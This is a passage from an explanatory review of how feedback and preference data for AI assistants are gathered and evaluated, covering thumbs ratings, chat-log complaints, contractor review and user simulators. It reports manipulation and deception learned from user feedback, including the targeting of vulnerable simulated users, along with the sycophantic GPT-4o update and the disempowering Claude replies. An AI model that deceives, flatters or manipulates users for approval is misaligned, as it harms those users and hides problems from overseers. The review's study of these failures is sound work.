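In training, all the hindsight and the customers who gave feedback were simulated. The people in the final test shopped for imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers had assigned. The results are strong evidence for the mechanism, but they come from a setting built to expose it, where one fact, listed in a table, determines whether the advice was good.

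Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. This holds if the simulation ignores the chatbot's claims, which is easy in a shop with a product table. But a simulator predicting how Dana's sister will take a text has only the conversation to go on, and the assistant helped write it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more adaptive simulation.

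### Asking raters to look further ahead

An easier method is to ask people which reply they expect to help more in the long run. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, used this method with replies to people seeking advice on Reddit. They first used an AI judge to compare the approaches taken in the replies. It classified 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as supportive reassurance, compared with 46.2% of replies that Reddit users had voted for. People challenged the poster or gave purely practical help much more often than the models did.

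The team then trained Olmo 3 7B to vary its approach. The most successful version first learned from AI-written replies that took a similar approach to a human reply, and then trained on an AI judge's quality ratings. In a blind test, 159 people with experience of giving advice ranked its replies against those of the original model and two others. They did this twice, first by what the person receiving the reply would want now, and then by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting.

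The new model beat the original 49.5% of the time on what people would want now and 56.3% of the time on longer-term help. The 6.8-point gap has a 95% interval of 2.7 to 11.0, so it is probably real but modest. A developer who asked only about immediate appeal would have found the two models about equally good.

The same raters thought the new model's replies had slightly more potential for harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the AI judges had predicted less. In an earlier test with 178 raters, models trained simply to copy people's Reddit replies ranked above the original only about a quarter of the time on either question. Those models challenged people more, often cynically, but the test can't show which features of their replies the raters disliked.

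Kumar and colleagues did not measure real outcomes, and the raters were judging other people's problems. Asking raters about longer-term help broadens what they consider, but their answers are still predictions, which a confident reply can inflate.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Chat applications can collect immediate ratings from millions of real users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) simulated training on such ratings. Their models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive simulated users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on typical users would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

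The experiment used simulated users whose feedback a model could game, so it shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. About six months later, a milder case occurred in a real OpenAI product.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the several already used in training. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

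OpenAI wrote that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards them. It gave no results for the same update without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. The signal still has some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which are mostly judgements in the moment. It therefore had the same weakness as the new reward signal and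 was poorly suited to detecting that signal's effects.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure that. It decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

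### Which conversations users of Claude rate highly

The largest study of this question with real users is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or with actions that don't fit their values. The paper calls this *disempowerment potential*. In severe cases, Claude had answered "CONFIRMED" to a user's story of persecution, called a partner "toxic", or written romantic messages that users sent word for word. These cases are rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the study found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, for such value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for such actions in 1 in 6,000.

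The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The ratings changed where the text suggested that something had actually happened:

- When users seemed to have acted against their own values, or to have taken on judgements that weren't theirs, ratings were well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".
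- When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average.

The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because an expression of regret was often the reason a conversation was placed in that group. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. They suggest that even a rating given after the harm has happened won't reveal it if the person hasn't noticed it.

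Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress may also be grateful for any help. So the study is good evidence that users don't give these conversations worse thumbs ratings, but weaker evidence that they prefer them to conversations with more careful replies.

Sharma and colleagues then tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They invented 360 conversations that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select replies from larger and larger samples. The share of selected replies that were disempowering barely changed as the samples grew. The model didn't favour such replies, as it might have if trained on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but it didn't reliably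 reject them either.

Anderson and colleagues cite experiments that give some idea of the harm. In one, published by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, sycophantic AI made people less willing to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. In another, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being didn't improve.

### When the conversation changes the judge

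The users who adopted false beliefs and stayed satisfied are a real example of Dana's situation, in which she decides that she is better off without her sister. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already explained why such cases are so hard to handle in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward also depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. Developers then have to decide whether to rely on the person's judgement from before the change or after it.

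In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects to them at first and would score being shown one at −100. Seeing one makes him believe them, and he then scores each further one at +100.

| Whose judgement the system maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it has at least three steps, because later approval outweighs the first objection |
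| Bob's at the end | Shows them even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Never shows them, but if he starts as a believer, works to keep him one |

A hindsight rating is Bob's judgement at the end. The rater has seen what happened, so the rating avoids errors that come from not knowing the facts, but it also fully rewards changing the rater's mind. This couldn't matter much in the shopping study, since a buyer who needed 8K resolution still needed it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues put standard RLHF in the same category, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

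Going by what people wanted at the start also has drawbacks. Someone who begins therapy attached to unhealthy ways of thinking would get a chatbot that encourages those ways of thinking. The paper also borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into years of unhappiness.

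Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. It makes slow persuasion impossible or not worth the effort, but clickbait is rewarded in a single step, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the resulting loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Each either rewards influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. Their most cautious proposal allows the AI to act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as satisfied as with no AI, which in Bob's case means the AI does nothing.

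They also point out that the mathematics can't show which influence is bad. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with difficult novels that Bob resists at first and then loves, and every number stayed the same, many people would call the influence an education. Dana's later approval should therefore be weighed with other evidence, such as what she wanted before the conversation and whether her new beliefs about her sister are true.

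### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (September 2026), followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile from a survey they had filled in.

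Personalisation had less effect than many people have feared. Participants with a personalised chatbot didn't feel closer to it, accept more impossible suggestions from it in a test of over-reliance, or report more intimate conversations. They also didn't report more regret about what they had shared or decided during the study. The estimated difference in regret was 0.13 standard deviations for the survey group and 0.08 for the memory group, neither statistically significant. The survey group's result is compatible with anything from no effect to about 0.3, so it rules out a large increase but not a small one.

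Participants answered the question about regret right after the fifth conversation, when many would have had little time to act on the advice. Someone in Dana's position, for example, might have sent her text only that morning. The result is reassuring about sharing personal details with a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether people later regret following its advice.

With repeated use, people in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful each day and felt closer to it, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat. By the end, they were more accepting of friendship with chatbots and of telling them intimate things. People who used the memory-based and unpersonalised chatbots also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts.

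Akbulut and colleagues attribute the general changes to repeated exposure, but every group used a chatbot, so some of the changes could have come from spending five days thinking about relationships or answering the same questions. Whatever the cause, participants' attitudes had shifted by the time they gave their day-five ratings, so a rise in ratings over a week doesn't necessarily mean that the replies improved.

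### Why later judgements don't settle it

Later ratings also depend on when and how someone asks for them. Dana might form one opinion of the advice on the day her sister finally phones and a different one after a lonely weekend.

Luck is an easier problem to deal with. Suppose patient advice mends 70% of quarrels and blunt advice mends 55%. If we compare one case of each, patient advice succeeds where blunt advice fails 31.5% of the time, and the reverse happens 16.5% of the time. About a third of the comparisons with a clear winner therefore favour the worse advice. But more data can average out these errors, as with the randomly chosen labels discussed earlier. People's liking for agreeable replies is a shared bias, so collecting more ratings made in the moment only repeats it. Outcomes are therefore worth collecting even though each one is unreliable. Rare disasters are the exception,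 because advice that ruins one life in a thousand will look fine in almost any sample.

The outcome being measured also has to be the one the user cares about. It is easy to record whether the sisters are speaking, but Dana may have cared more about finally telling the truth.

The hardest objection is that Dana asked for a blunt text, and an assistant that holds it back because she would be grateful later is overruling an adult about her own family. Anderson and colleagues take this seriously and want companies to offer training for long-term well-being only as an option. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it. They accept that default settings and labels would still steer people. They also accept that follow-up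 questions about people's lives raise privacy problems, so they want these questions to be optional and minimal too.

Choosing in advance doesn't remove the conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but if she can always overrule it, it gives way exactly when she had asked it not to.

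## Feedback from real users and from simulated ones

Asking people later how advice turned out takes more of their time than a single comparison, and even single comparisons are expensive. It is cheaper for developers to use the reactions people already have to an assistant's replies in ordinary use, or to have a language model play the user when no person is available.

### Turning complaints into labels

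Suppose Dana asks a model for a packing list for a weekend in Scotland, then replies, "you forgot a raincoat". She has judged the list without being asked. Such evidence in a user's ordinary messages is called *implicit feedback*. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) classify it using a scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), which has one category for praise and four for complaints.

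| Kind of feedback | What Dana might write |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great list, thanks" |
| Rephrasing | "I meant a list for hiking, not for a city break" |
| Pointing out a fault | "This list is no good" |
| Pointing out a fault and correcting it | "You forgot a raincoat" |
| Asking for something missing | "How many pairs of socks?" |

Chat logs are far too large to sort by hand, so a language model does it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, applied this idea to WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT:

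1. GPT-4o marks the user messages that show satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using a list of nine signs of each.
2. It summarises what the user seems to want, such as short and direct answers.
3. The conversation up to the criticised reply becomes the context, and the criticised reply becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o writes a new reply that follows the summary, with an added instruction to be safe. This becomes the chosen reply.

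About 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained a signal, and the procedure produced 20,281 examples. These differ from ordinary preference labels because the user criticised one reply and never saw the other. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two replies in 500 examples, using the user's wishes as a checklist. It picked its own new reply a little over 70% of the time, so a fair number of the "chosen" replies may be no better than the ones they replaced.

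*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses the criticised reply as the rejected one, but the model in training writes the chosen reply after it is given the user's complaint and an instruction to do better. The model writes new chosen replies in every round as it improves, but nobody checks that they are better than the rejected ones.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, do without pairs. They give each reply a satisfaction level y from 1 to 4, according to whether the user rejected it, corrected an error, engaged with it or expressed satisfaction. A reward model then predicts the chance that a reply exceeds each level and adds up the results:

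$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these chances are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.7. Unlike Bradley and Terry's scores, these have a fixed scale, so developers can compare replies from different conversations. That could help show whether the earlier conversation has left the user worse off, which turn-level comparisons never do. On 948 replies from WildChat, the model separated welcome replies from unwelcome ones much better than conventional reward models did, though the same automatic procedure produced the test labels.

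### How much the three methods gained

All three methods improved the models they trained. The last column gives the best result from a competing method in the same study.

| Method and model trained | Test | Before | After | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, Phi 3 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| WildFeedback, Phi 3 | Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
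| WildReward, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six tests | 58.1 | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| DRIFT, Qwen2.5 7B | WildBench | 48.7 | 51.7 | 48.9 |
| DRIFT, Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 39.7 | 42.7 | 41.4 |

The dataset compared with WildFeedback used no feedback from users. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset, and picked the better one. This method accounts for most of Phi 3's gain, and for Qwen 2, UltraFeedback did slightly better than WildFeedback on two of the three benchmarks. WildFeedback had a clearer advantage on held-out conversations in which users had complained, where a Llama 3 model trained on it beat one trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time.

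Most of DRIFT's gain on AlpacaEval 2 came before the main training. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on 491 pairs from conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with one reply and satisfied with its revision. This raised the length-adjusted score from 39.7 to 42.1, and the main training then raised it to 42.7. The 491 pairs are the closest thing in the logs to real preference labels, since the same person reacted to both replies. They came from about one conversation in 180.

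Praise was much less useful. A competing method treated replies that had satisfied users as the chosen ones, and the model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9. Wang and colleagues think that a fixed set of replies becomes outdated as the model changes. WildChat's replies came from 2023 versions of GPT, so the newer model may have been learning to imitate a weaker one.

WildReward scored lower than seven of eight conventional reward models on RewardBench, but scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long wrong answers. If so, implicit feedback might correct some of the bias towards length in paid comparisons.

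User feedback also introduces new errors. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and fix 572 such labels among about 186,000, or 0.3%. Before the fixes, their smaller reward model scored a proper refusal higher in only 28.5% of test cases; after them, it did so in 90.4%. But on harmless requests, the rate at which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

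### When the complaint teaches the wrong lesson

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies from 20,000 conversations at a time, and fine-tuned two small models on the rewritten replies. They scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores with WildChat data.

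| Replies used for training | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten from the request alone | 6.19 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst of the three on real requests. For Vicuna, it was worse than no training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaints may help only with easier tasks, or that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

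Dana's dinner menu shows how the second could happen. When she remembers her vegan guest, she writes "make it vegan". A method that uses her complaint generates a vegan menu and trains the model to give it in reply to the original request, which said nothing about vegans. One such example does little harm, but thousands teach a model to add requirements that nobody mentioned. It would be better for the model to learn to ask about diets, but neither reply in the pair does that.

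Reward model scores for the rewritten replies fit this explanation. When the model was given only the original request, it scored the reply that used the complaint above one written from scratch 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%. Replies that used the complaint were therefore rated much worse as answers to the original request, and no better as answers to the request and complaint together.

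The harm isn't inevitable. WildFeedback builds its chosen replies in much the same way and still produced gains on other tests, and DRIFT improved on WildBench itself. But the WildBench scores in Liu and colleagues' study are a good reason to test any such method on detailed requests before relying on it.

### Who complains, and what silence means

Published estimates of how common implicit feedback is vary widely. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second user message in 30 of them.

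Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. Liu and colleagues classify a request for missing information as a complaint, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a possible sign of engagement and therefore mildly positive. "How many pairs of socks?" could lower a reply's score in one dataset and raise it in the other. A reader can't tell from the message which is right, because Dana may be annoyed that the list gave no numbers, or pleased enough with it to start packing.

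Detecting feedback automatically is also unreliable. With the best prompt Liu and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. GPT-4o did better for Shi and colleagues, but it agreed only moderately with people on dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50), the signal that the study's preference pairs depend on.

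People who give feedback are also unusual. Wang and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of users are willing to click a rating button or rank replies, and note that these users tend to hold strong opinions. More people comment within a conversation, but Shi and colleagues found that users were about twice as likely to do so when dissatisfied. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thank a model for answering something it should have refused, or praise it to coax out more.

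When a user doesn't comment on a reply, that doesn't mean the reply was fine. Of the neutral messages that Peng and colleagues checked by hand, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. Dana may have moved on because the packing list was perfect or because she gave up on it. The last reply in a conversation never gets a response, so none of these methods can label it, although it is often the one that solved the problem.

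A follow-up can also express a new wish, as Dana's request for a vegan menu did. Suppose an assistant gives 800 good replies and 200 bad ones. Users ask for a change after 40% of the bad replies, and after 3% of the good ones because they have thought of something else. That makes 80 requests after bad replies and 24 after good ones, so 23% of the requests are misleading as a sign of a bad reply. If the assistant improves until 950 replies in 1,000 are good, and users behave as before, 20 requests follow bad replies and about 28 follow good ones, so most of them are misleading. Implicit feedback therefore gets less reliable as assistants improve, unless the method separates corrections from changes of plan.

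Collecting feedback from many users makes one person's habits, such as never saying thank you, matter less, but it doesn't help with biases that most users share. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many people.

### Asking users to score every reply

The direct way to find out what silent users think is to ask them. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 115 Chinese speakers held 1,833 conversations with AI assistants and then scored each of the 8,060 replies they received from 1 to 5. The researchers set the tasks, which involved planning meals, gifts, trips or lessons, but told participants to follow their own needs and tastes. Participants were mostly content, with an average score of 4.23 and 16% of replies scoring 3 or less.

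Participants scored the replies to their own requests, including replies they hadn't commented on. They gave the scores after the conversation ended, so they knew whether an early reply had helped later on, but they didn't yet know whether the trip went well.

Wang and colleagues then tested how well models could predict the scores of 90 of these people on 6,474 replies. The models saw the conversation up to the reply but not what the user wrote next. The best evaluator in the main test first read the same person's scores on other kinds of task and wrote notes on what separated that person's 3s from their 4s, and their 4s from their 5s.

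| Method | Correlation with users' scores | Detection of low scores (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no information about the user | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| The same, with a detailed scoring guide | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Copying the user's score for the most similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with notes on the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.36 means that the predictions account for about 13% of the variation in scores. Copying an old score did nearly as well, so much of the predictable variation was probably in how generous each person is with high scores. Notes on the user helped more with finding low scores, but the result was still modest. If 16% of replies are unsatisfactory, labelling every reply unsatisfactory would give an F1 of about 0.27, which is better than either model achieved without information about the user.

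All of these used Qwen3-8B, a small model. GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.42 with similar notes on a subset of 20 people. A stronger model would probably do better still, but some of the variation may be impossible to predict, since people score similar replies differently on different days.

This result is a reason for concern about using a general-purpose AI judge as a stand-in for users, because the judge may be right that a reply is good and still be wrong about whether a particular user liked it. The participants were disproportionately students and the tasks were all planning, so the figures could differ for other users and tasks. Chat-log methods assume that a user's next message reveals their satisfaction with the last reply, and the same data could also show how well it does.

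### Contractors who read real chats

Companies can also pay outsiders to judge real users' conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which drew on leaked documents, reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

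Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can show past uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). They check whether the reply answers the request, and look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrases. The chatbot also mustn't pretend to have a life of its own, for instance by claiming to be a chef. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers flag only obvious factual errors, and one described the rules as constantly changing and often contradictory.

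OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a chat, but has acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. According to its description of the filter, it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there is little context. When 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. Its policy does say that authorised staff and service providers may see content to improve its models, and users can opt out of having their chats used for this purpose.

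Whether that is enough notice is now a legal question. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected their conversations, even if no contractor could identify them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users in the United States have filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading people about their privacy. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email.

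The advantages for preference data are that the requests are real and that the reviewer, like any outside annotator, has less reason than the user to reward flattery. If Dana wrote "no, shorter", the reviewer can also see that, and the memory summary may help explain why.

But the reviewer can't tell whether Dana acted on a reply, or whether she left because she was satisfied. If she likes emojis, the reviewer will still mark them down, because the guidelines describe what OpenAI wants from ChatGPT in general. The memory summary may be months out of date. If Dana asks for a restaurant near her flat and the privacy filter removes the street name, the reviewer can't tell whether the suggestions were any good. These ratings are useful evidence of whether a reply met a standard, but much weaker evidence of what the user wanted.

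### Why training needs simulated users

Chat logs, like most comparison datasets, don't show how the user would have responded to a different reply, and better labelling can't fix this.

Real people can't fill this gap at the scale of training. Peng and colleagues trained a policy with WildReward using about 20,000 prompts, with eight replies to each. Continuing each conversation for four more exchanges would take 640,000 user messages. At 30 seconds a message, that is more than 5,000 hours, and the next version of the model would need new messages.

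Developers therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user's part. MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all depend on one. The simulator writes the user's next message and often also rates the user's satisfaction, and it can be good at one and bad at the other.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study people took that role.

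The simulators were too cooperative. They wrote in similar styles and rarely showed the frustration or vagueness of real customers, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the assistants more favourably than people did. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic users, so better models may not fix the problem.

Simulated users' excessive patience matters a lot for clarifying questions. In the biscuit example, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.6, but the 0.9 assumes that Dana answers. If some users leave when they get a question instead of a recipe, and those conversations are worth nothing, asking is worth 0.9 times the share who stay. Once more than a third leave, the assistant should guess. An assistant trained with a simulator that always answers will learn to ask too often.

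In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the retail tasks from τ-bench, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Assistants did worse with simulated users than with real people on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users were also poorer substitutes for some groups, especially speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant could therefore improve in simulation while serving those users badly.

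*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. It uses 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics tutoring or document writing. The best simulators received a profile of the user, including their background and how they write messages. These simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks.

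These results are compatible, because a simulator can rank assistants roughly correctly while overrating all of them. *SimulatorArena* supports using simulators to choose cheaply which assistants to test on people, at least for tutoring and writing. It doesn't justify reporting a simulated success rate as the rate real users would experience, and the two τ-bench studies are good evidence against doing so. Those two studies also suggest that a small difference between two assistants may disappear or reverse with another simulator.

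A simulator has to match people more closely when it is used for training than when it is used for ranking. With a correlation of 0.7, it still rates many replies highly that people dislike, and a policy trained to maximise its ratings will tend to find those replies, just as it finds the errors of a reward model. It seems safer to use the simulator only to write the user's messages and to base the reward on something else, such as task success or a model trained on real users' judgements. CollabLLM's trial showed that the benefits of training with simulated users can carry over to people, but simulation alone could not have shown this.

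### Whose behaviour a simulator copies

Training user simulators on real conversations can make them more lifelike, but simulators also inherit the differences between the datasets they are trained on. In October 2026, Suh and Chang reported in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* that a classifier could identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

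The differences aren't surprising, given how researchers collected the data. Many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were comparing models, while WildChat's users got free access to GPT in return for sharing their conversations and mostly used it for everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues found longer conversations and more detailed instructions in WildChat, and more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS. A simulator could reproduce either group perfectly and still be a poor model of someone like Dana, who has used the same assistant for months. A simulator trained on LMSYS would give an assistant very little practice with people who rely on it, because so many of the users it imitates were testing models.

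## What a dataset of real multi-turn preferences must record

No public dataset seems to cover real users working on their own tasks over several sessions and include both which replies they preferred and their later reports of how things turned out. Chat logs contain real users' aims but not choices between replies, and most comparison datasets cover only a few turns. Anyone building such a dataset has to decide what to record, weighing the value of each item against the time and privacy users would give up.

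### Ten things to record

| What to record | Error it exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's goal, in their own words, before the first reply | Outsiders guess the goal wrongly, or users adjust it to fit the reply | About a minute per session |
| The full history, including stored notes and the model version | Nobody can tell whether the assistant ignored a remark or never received it | A greater risk of identifying people |
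| Alternatives that the software assigns at random, with the odds | Position on the screen, or the user's own selection, passes for quality | Some users get a reply they like less |
| What happens after some rejected replies | A useful question loses to a quick answer | Extra conversations, or worse ones |
| Strength of preference, with "no preference" and "don't know" | Forced guesses count as much as firm choices | Fewer pairs that can train a standard reward model |
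| Some repeated items, reworded or reordered | Guesses and effects of wording pass for preferences | Labels that cover no new ground |
| Context, such as the deadline and who the result is for | A preference for weekdays becomes a preference for always | More questions, and more identifying detail |
| Reasons for the choice | A reply wins for its dessert, and the model learns to ask about diets | A sentence or two of typing |
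| Events between sessions | The assistant keeps serving a superseded preference | Regular surveys that people may abandon |
| Later ratings and outcomes | Agreeable advice scores well and turns out badly | Weeks of waiting |

Recording the user's goal before the conversation starts lets researchers compare later judgements with it. If a user finally approves a plan she would have rejected at the start, they can see that her view changed, though they still have to decide whether the assistant informed her or just persuaded her.

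Rejected replies need the most careful design. Asking people to continue two conversations from every pair would double the work. A cheaper method is to continue from the user's choice most of the time and from the other reply in a random 10% of cases. Say that 1,000 users each see a direct answer and a clarifying question, and 700 of them pick the answer. The software then gives the question to 270 people who wanted it and 70 who didn't. If the first group values the finished conversation at 0.9 and the second at 0.7, the plain average is 0.86. That is too high, because the 70 stand for 700 people. Weighting each conversation by one over its probability corrects this:

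$$\text{value of asking}\approx\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{270\times0.9}{0.9}+\frac{70\times0.7}{0.1}\right)=0.76$$

If the people who picked the answer and got it rate their conversations at only 0.65, they would have done better with the reply they turned down. Researchers couldn't find this out without the random 10%. A study would have to leave out conversations where a worse reply could do real harm, such as medical emergencies.

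Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs before anyone can check whether its labels are valid: the same items in different sessions, equivalent items in different words, a random order of presentation, and several items on the same quality from each annotator. The last of these helps to show whether two people mean the same thing by "helpful". Developers have to plan for all of this at the start, because they can't add it after annotation ends.

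### One user's record

Here is what the record might look like if Dana, an accountant, used an assistant to plan a move into teaching.

| | 12 January | 9 February | 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether to leave accounting | Choose a training course | Decide when to resign |
| History the assistant could see | None | First session, and the note "wants to move fast" | Both sessions and the same note |
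| Context | Sunday evening, no deadline | Lunch break, application due in ten days | Evening, course starts in September |
| Events since last time | – | Her partner lost his job | She got a part-time place |
| Reply A | A 12-month plan for leaving | A full-time course | Resign in June |
| Reply B | A question about her savings | A part-time course | Ask for a three-day week |
| Choice and strength | A, slightly | B, strongly | No preference |
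| Reason | "I wanted something concrete" | "We need my salary now" | "It depends on my boss" |
| Conversation continued from | B, by the 10% draw | B, her choice | A, by a coin toss |
| Repeated pair | – | January's pair, order swapped: B, slightly | February's pair, reworded: B, strongly |
| Rating on the day | 3 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Rating four weeks later | 5: "it stopped me resigning" | 5 | Due in May |
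| Outcome so far | Still employed | Place offered | Unknown |

An ordinary comparison dataset would keep Dana's choice of A in January and B in February, and would probably leave out April. The January label would count against asking about savings, even though Dana was later glad to have been asked.

In February, she gave a different answer to the January pair. She may have guessed the first time, or she may have changed her mind because her partner had since lost his job or because she had seen what the question led to. To estimate how often people guess, researchers should repeat some pairs within a session, before anything has had time to change.

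The February note, "wants to move fast", is the assistant's inference and may never have been right. Keeping it in the record lets researchers check whether it biased later replies towards the full-time course and the early resignation.

### Why the alternatives must differ

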